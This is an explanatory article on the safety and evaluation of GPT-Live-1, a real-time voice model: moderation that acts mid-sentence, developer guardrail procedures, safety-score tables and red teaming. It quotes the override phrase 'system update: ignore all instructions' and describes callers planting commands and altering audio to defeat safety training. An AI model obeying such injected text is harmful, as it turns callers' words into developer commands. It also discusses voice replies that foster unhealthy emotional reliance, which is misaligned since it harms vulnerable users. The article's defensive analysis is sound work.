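Real speech is also rare in these tests. Of 21 benchmarks that test whether an agent completes a task, five use recordings of people. Only one of those five, Full-Duplex-Bench 3, executes the agent's function calls, and it uses mock tools. Negi and colleagues therefore found no test that plays real callers' speech to an agent and then checks the result in a realistic database.

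Callers can change a request during a lookup, as Rowan's caller did when she switched from Thursday to Friday. None of the three published reports that Negi and colleagues examined in detail measured whether the task was still in the right state after an interruption, and this is the most important omission for GPT-Live-1.

*Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) describes a benchmark for these situations. While a task is running, the simulated user may ask how it is going, change its priority, cancel it or add another. The user may also interrupt the agent's announcement of a result, to pause it or ask a question, and the agent then has to resume the announcement. An agent could do well on τ-Voice but badly on this benchmark, because τ-Voice's functions finish instantly, leaving no time to change a request while it is running.

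Pass@1 also doesn't measure whether the call was pleasant or short. Negi and colleagues cite EVA-Bench, a test that scores both accuracy and the caller's experience. No system scored above 50% on both.

In OpenAI's September announcement, Yelp's Alex Levy says that GPT-Live-1 was more accurate than Yelp's traditional voice system and brought "meaningful improvements in call handling rates" for reservations and food orders. This testimonial is the announcement's only evidence of how well the model completes tasks for real callers. Levy gives no figures and doesn't define a handled call. If Yelp counts every call that ends without a transfer to staff, a call that produced the wrong order would count as handled. A business can learn more about how well the model completes tasks from its own calls.

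## Safety tests and safeguards

Users hear GPT-Live-1's words while the model is still producing the rest of the sentence, so safety checks have to act mid-sentence, often before it's clear how the sentence will end. OpenAI warns developers that a correction can't retract audio the caller has already heard, whereas the operator of a text chatbot can check a reply before it appears or delete it a moment later.

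A safety check on live speech may have to judge a sentence before it is finished. If the model were saying, "You should take all of those tablets back to the pharmacy," a check that reacted at "tablets" would cut off sensible advice, but waiting for the end of each sentence would let dangerous advice through. At an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, even a one-second check lets through two or three more words, which is enough to name a drug.

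A turn-based voice system can check what the user says before the model answers. LiteLLM, a program that sits between an application and its AI models, runs such a check after speech-to-text has transcribed the user's turn, according to its *Realtime API Guardrails* documentation. The check can catch a transcript that reads "system update: ignore all instructions". GPT-Live-1 may start answering before the user has finished, so checks on the user's speech also have to run while the conversation continues.

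### Safeguards in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the July launch, the system checks both the user's and the model's speech during the conversation. When it detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the model, play a spoken safety message or show sources of support as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the voice conversation. OpenAI also adapted ChatGPT's existing self-harm support for voice conversations, including an offer of expert-vetted crisis helplines.

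A spoken message matters more when the user is driving, because they won't read a helpline number on a screen. Ending the call is a reliable way to stop unsafe speech, but it may also cut off someone in distress, for whom a mistaken hang-up could be worse than a clumsy reply. OpenAI doesn't say which situations count as higher-risk or how often the system ends a call by mistake.

OpenAI trained the model to behave in an age-appropriate way with teenagers. Parents can use ChatGPT's parental controls to decide whether their teenager may use voice. If a conversation shows signs of possible self-harm or suicidal intent, ChatGPT may notify parents who have linked their accounts.

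OpenAI uses the same monitoring, review and enforcement for voice as for text, which lets it measure how common a problem is across many calls and act against people who break its rules. For biological and chemical risks, automated monitors can end a call, and users who repeatedly abuse the service may get a degraded version of it.

### Safeguards for developers

According to OpenAI, the API's own moderation ends the session in some cases. When a safety filter does this, the closing message gives "content" as the reason, so the developer can tell a safety stop from a lost connection. In other cases, moderation cuts off the rest of the model's current speech and sends the application an error, but leaves the call open. If the application ignores that error, a caller to Northstar Repairs hears Rowan stop mid-sentence and doesn't know why.

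OpenAI's guide to this moderation doesn't mention a spoken safety message or a helpline, so a developer who wants either will probably need to supply it. ChatGPT's parental controls don't protect a teenager who phones a business, because they work through a ChatGPT account, which the caller isn't using.

Developers also need checks that suit their own business. A bank's agent, for example, may have to avoid giving investment advice, which OpenAI's moderation has no reason to block. OpenAI suggests the following procedure:

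1. The application collects the transcript of both speakers as it arrives.
2. A small, fast model checks the growing text and reports whether it has found a problem.
3. If it has, the application marks the request as blocked. It consults that mark before it runs any function, including jobs already in the queue.
4. The application cancels related work where it can and discards results that arrive late.
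5. It logs the decision and sends the voice model an instruction, for example to stop speaking, refuse briefly and wait.

OpenAI says the application should keep an action blocked if a check fails or takes too long. This protects the database when a check crashes, because an action such as a booking can wait for approval. Speech normally reaches the caller unless something stops it, so to protect the conversation as well, the developer must hold back the audio and accept the delay.

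The corrective instruction should contain only the developer's words. If the application copied the caller's words into it, a caller could plant a command that the model would treat as coming from the developer. The instruction also doesn't guarantee silence. To ensure it, the application has to mute playback and discard any queued audio, and it shouldn't unmute playback just because the API has acknowledged the instruction.

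### Two sets of difficult prompts

OpenAI scored the July models on two new sets of prompts. It built one from recorded voice conversations that people had agreed to share to help improve its models. It filtered out ineligible recordings, reduced the personal information in the rest, transcribed the audio, and then generated and graded each model's response. For each category, it built the test around cases in which the models behind Advanced Voice Mode (AVM) had not yet given ideal responses. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.00.

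| Real users' prompts | AVM | GPT-Live-1 | Change | AVM mini | GPT-Live-1 mini | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | +0.23 | 0.60 | 0.94 | +0.34 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | +0.07 | 0.81 | 0.92 | +0.11 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | +0.01 | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.84 | +0.06 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
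| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | −0.06 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.00 |

The new models scored higher than their predecessors in six of twelve comparisons, the same in four and lower in two. The largest gains were on illicit behavior. The larger of the two declines was on emotional reliance, where GPT-Live-1 scored lower than AVM. Each new model also had its lowest score in the table on emotional reliance.

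OpenAI doesn't define the scores in the system card. In an earlier addendum to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI described a measure called "not_unsafe", for which a language model checks whether each response breaks the relevant policy. For emotional reliance, the model looked for disallowed content related to unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. If the GPT-Live scores work the same way, GPT-Live-1's score of 0.82 means that 82% of its responses passed and 18% failed, compared with 12% failing for AVM.

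For the second set, OpenAI used its safety policies to generate written prompts that tested the boundaries of each policy and rare cases, then turned the prompts into speech. It again focused on areas where it expected its existing models to do badly.

| Synthetic prompts | AVM | GPT-Live-1 | Change | AVM mini | GPT-Live-1 mini | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.61 | 0.97 | +0.36 | 0.80 | 0.96 | +0.16 |
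| Illicit behavior | 0.63 | 0.97 | +0.34 | 0.63 | 0.97 | +0.34 |
| Mental health | 0.57 | 0.84 | +0.27 | 0.47 | 0.81 | +0.34 |
| Self-harm | 0.72 | 0.98 | +0.26 | 0.71 | 0.96 | +0.25 |
| Sexual content | 0.76 | 0.97 | +0.21 | 0.85 | 0.95 | +0.10 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.72 | 0.91 | +0.19 | 0.72 | 0.89 | +0.17 |
| Hate | 0.87 | 1.00 | +0.13 | 0.82 | 0.98 | +0.16 |
| Personal data | 0.90 | 0.97 | +0.07 | 0.79 | 0.97 | +0.18 |

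Every score improved on these prompts, including emotional reliance. The mental health score improved a great deal but was still the lowest for both new models. The mini model, which people on the free plan heard, scored lower than the full-size model on mental health in both sets.

OpenAI doesn't describe testing what happens when a user interrupts a warning or talks over a refusal, though users can easily do both with a full-duplex model. A reply that passes a safety test as a whole may be less safe if the user hears only the first half.

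### Why the two sets disagree

On emotional reliance, AVM scored 0.72 on the synthetic prompts and 0.88 on the real ones, while GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91 and 0.82. The two sets must therefore test somewhat different things, because if one were simply harder, both models should score lower on it.

OpenAI explains that the synthetic prompts have clear risks built in, while real users' prompts are often ambiguous, with longer histories and persistent attempts to steer the model. This difference matters a lot for emotional reliance. A synthetic prompt might be "You're the only one I need, so I'm going to stop seeing my friends", and a well-trained model can recognize the danger from that sentence alone. A real user might talk to ChatGPT every evening and mention in passing that she has skipped dinner with her sister again. A warm reply would be harmless in most conversations, and the problem is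 only noticeable given what she said before.

The training may also resemble the synthetic test, because OpenAI wrote the test prompts from its safety policies and presumably trains its models to follow the same policies. A model could learn the clear cases well without getting much better at the ambiguous ones. OpenAI cautions that good results on the synthetic test may not carry over to real use.

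The choice of prompts also affects the comparison, in GPT-Live-1's favor. A new model with different weaknesses will tend to look better on cases picked because the old one handled them badly, even if it isn't safer overall. Prompts that AVM handled well but GPT-Live-1 doesn't are likely to be missing. GPT-Live-1's lower score on emotional reliance therefore deserves more attention than an equal drop on a random sample would.

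Neither set measures how often harm occurs in ordinary use. In its GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI describes such offline tests as closer to a worst case and contrasts them with measurements of live use, which can show how common a problem is. A model that fails 18% of the conversations in the real-user set would fail in 18 of every million voice conversations if one in 10,000 were that difficult, and in 1,800 of every million if one in 100 were. In July OpenAI said that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, counting those who only dictate, so even the lower rate could affect many people.

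### Could the fall on emotional reliance be chance?

OpenAI calls GPT-Live-1's fall from 0.88 to 0.82 a slight regression that isn't statistically significant, and says the same of the mini's fall from 0.97 to 0.95 on sexual content. It doesn't give the number of prompts or name the statistical test, so outsiders can't check either claim directly. But they can work out how many prompts a test would have needed to detect falls of this size.

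Suppose that each score is the share of prompts a model passed, that both models had the same number of prompts, *n*, and that all the results are independent:

1. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is the pass rate times the failure rate. That is 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056 for AVM and 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476 for GPT-Live-1, or 0.2532 in total.
2. The standard error of the difference between the two scores, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is √(0.2532 / *n*).
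3. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level calls a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, so the fall of 0.06 has to be at least 1.96 × √(0.2532 / *n*).
4. Solving for *n* gives 1.96² × 0.2532 / 0.06², or about 270 prompts per model.

With fewer than about 270 prompts, the test would miss a fall of this size. The same formula gives these thresholds for other changes on the real users' prompts:

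| Change | Prompts per model needed |
|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1, self-harm, 0.89 to 0.96 | About 110 |
| GPT-Live-1, emotional reliance, 0.88 to 0.82 | About 270 |
| GPT-Live-1 mini, mental health, 0.78 to 0.84 | About 330 |
| GPT-Live-1 mini, sexual content, 0.97 to 0.95 | About 740 |

If the test sets for different categories were about the same size, dismissing the fall on emotional reliance would also mean dismissing the mini's improvement on mental health. The improvement on illicit behavior is large enough to detect with a few dozen prompts.

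If OpenAI used 200 prompts, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 1 point. The result would not be statistically significant, but a serious decline would fit the data much better than an improvement. OpenAI would have needed about 550 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 6 points.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because both models probably answered the same prompts. If they did, a paired test, which uses only the prompts where the two models' results differ, could detect the fall with fewer prompts. For example, AVM might fail 12 of 100 prompts, and GPT-Live-1 might fail the same 12 plus another 6. If the models were equally safe, all six differences would go the same way only 3% of the time, so the fall would be significant. But if many prompts came from the same few users, they would provide less information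 than the same number of independent prompts, and the test would need more of them.

The table has twelve comparisons, so a few small declines could easily occur by chance. Still, the best estimate from the published scores is that GPT-Live-1 does somewhat worse than AVM on difficult conversations of this kind. The difference is not statistically significant, which is a reason to test more prompts, and OpenAI presumably has plenty of recordings to use.

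The July scores also don't apply to GPT-Live-1.1, the voice model ChatGPT users have heard since October. OpenAI has a separate system card for that model, and scores in any of these categories can rise or fall by several points with a new model.

### Becoming attached to a voice

Concern about emotional reliance on ChatGPT's voice predates GPT-Live. When OpenAI was rolling out Advanced Voice Mode for GPT-4o, Quartz reported, citing the company's safety report for that model, that OpenAI had noticed people in early testing using language that might indicate a connection with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought such remarks seemed benign but needed more investigation.

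Advanced Voice Mode also prompted OpenAI's first study of how the chatbot affected users' emotional well-being, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The voice sighed and paused to breathe, and during a live-streamed demonstration it became so flirtatious that OpenAI cut the sound.

GPT-Live-1 is even more humanlike, murmuring "mhmm" while people talk and waiting while they think. These habits could plausibly make it easier for users to become attached to the model, though OpenAI's July tests weren't designed to measure this. Raters preferred the new model after conversations of 5 to 10 minutes, which shows that people enjoyed talking to it, but tests this short can't measure whether they will talk to it instead of their friends three months later.

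The emotional-reliance scores don't resolve that question either if they work like the GPT-5 measure, which grades what the model says and not whether users come to rely on it. Someone could come to depend heavily on a voice that never says anything a grader would fault, because it is patient and always available. A model with a perfect score could therefore still do a good deal of harm, and one with a poor score might do little if few people have the kind of conversation the measure tests.

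In July OpenAI said it was introducing longer-term measurement and monitoring of emotional reliance, building on its earlier research. Data from months of real use would be much more informative than another set of prompts. But if heavy users turned out to be lonelier, that alone wouldn't show that the voice had made them so, because lonely people may choose to talk to ChatGPT more.

OpenAI could partly avoid this problem when it retires Advanced Voice Mode on December 11. Users who stayed with the old voice will move to GPT-Live that day, whether or not they want to, and OpenAI could compare how long they talk, and about what, before and after the change. They won't have switched because they were lonely, but they aren't typical users, and the holidays soon afterward could also affect how they use it.

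### Red teaming and the most severe risks

Before release, OpenAI had red teamers try to make the models misbehave. They included its own staff and outsiders, who worked in several languages. They tested the models without the live safeguards, which could have hidden weaknesses in the models' training. They did the first round before the models had any safety training, to establish a baseline, and completed two more as OpenAI improved its protections.

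Testers looked for several risks that are specific to sound. For example, a user may have a childlike voice or ask the model to identify a speaker. The testers also tried impersonation and altered the audio in ways that might defeat the safety training. Other tests covered scams, manipulation, self-harm and emotional reliance.

Early rounds of red teaming led OpenAI to focus on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI says later rounds confirmed that its protections were robust, but it doesn't report how many attacks the testers tried or how many succeeded. Although emotional reliance was a priority, GPT-Live-1 scored lower than its predecessor on real users' prompts in that category. The red teamers may have tried more obvious attacks, which the synthetic results suggest the new model handles well.

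OpenAI assesses the most severe risks separately under its Preparedness Framework, which tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither July model could plausibly reach the framework's "High" level in any of these categories when working without delegation.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI said the voice models can't run code and have little access to tools except through the models they delegate to. It promised to reassess the safeguards before giving the voice models more tools. It didn't test either voice model for self-improvement, because both were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several measures of intelligence. That reasoning is sound only if GPT-5.5 Thinking was below the High level for self-improvement.

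The condition "without delegation" does not reflect how people use the product. A user who asks ChatGPT a difficult chemistry question by voice may get an answer from one of OpenAI's most capable models. For such requests, OpenAI relies on that model's safeguards and on the monitors that can end a call.

### Impersonation and watermarks

In ChatGPT, GPT-Live speaks only in a set of predefined voices, and OpenAI says it has safeguards to prevent the model from imitating a real person. The red teamers found that the models complied with OpenAI's policies on voice cloning and impersonation by default, so OpenAI put more effort into other areas. Developers can request a custom voice based on a recording, but they need OpenAI's approval.

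On July 31 OpenAI announced that supported GPT-Live audio from ChatGPT and the API now carries a SynthID watermark. Google DeepMind's SynthID marks audio with a signal that software can detect. OpenAI's public verification tool can check supported audio files for the watermark, and developers can build the same check into their own software.

A watermark is useful when somebody has a recording and wants to know where it came from. A newsroom, for example, could check a supposed recording of a politician before publishing it. Someone who answers a scammer's phone call has no file to check during the call, so the watermark can help only with the investigation afterward. If OpenAI's tool finds no watermark, the voice may still be artificial, because another company's model could have produced it without a mark that the tool recognizes.

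### Does delegated work inherit the backend's safety?

OpenAI says that when a GPT-Live model delegates a task, the result will reflect the safety training of the model that does the work. If this holds, OpenAI doesn't have to train the voice model on every detail of a subject like dangerous chemistry, because GPT-5.5 has already been trained on what to refuse. This protects the user only if the voice model delegates the risky request, the backend model has good safety training and recognizes the risk, and its answer reaches the user without losing anything important.

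The voice model answers some remarks itself instead of delegating them to the backend. If a user says "You're easier to talk to than my husband," the reply doesn't require a web search or a calculation, so the voice model may well respond alone. The backend's safety training then has no effect on the reply.

Delegation to GPT-5.5 could help explain the scores on real users' prompts, since OpenAI ran its tests with delegation available, as in ChatGPT. The score for illicit behavior, a category in which users often want detailed information, rose sharply, while the scores for emotional reliance fell or stayed level, as one would expect if GPT-5.5 supplied much of the improvement. Delegation can't be the whole explanation, because emotional reliance improved on the synthetic prompts. OpenAI could check this explanation by repeating both tests with delegation switched off.

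When the voice model delegates a request, the backend may miss what makes the request risky, because it generally works from a transcript. "How many of these can I take?" is a routine question from an adult with a headache, but it needs a very different answer if the speaker is a child or is crying. The transcript has the same words in each case. The voice model can hear the difference, so its own safety training still matters.

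Safety information can also be lost when GPT-Live relays the backend's answer to the user. OpenAI trains GPT-Live to paraphrase results meant for speech. If the backend writes, "Two tablets every six hours, but none at all if you have liver disease," a shorter, more conversational version might leave out the second half, or the user might interrupt before hearing it. SALMONN-duo relayed its backend's answers almost perfectly, but those were short answers to trivia questions, and a model can get the main fact right while omitting the warning attached to it.

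In ChatGPT, OpenAI chooses a backend that has its own safety training. Developers who use the API can also choose a third-party model or their own backend, which might be a model trained never to refuse or an ordinary database with no safeguards against harmful requests. Such a backend would add no protection, but the voice model's own training and the API's moderation would still apply.

OpenAI made its claim about inherited safety in July, when GPT-Live ran only in ChatGPT. In ChatGPT, the claim is reasonable for the substance of delegated work but less certain for what the user hears. It doesn't apply to every product developers have built since September. A developer who replaces OpenAI's backend can't assume that GPT-Live and the new backend would together score 0.97 on illicit behavior, and should test the safety of the spoken answers as well as the backend's text.
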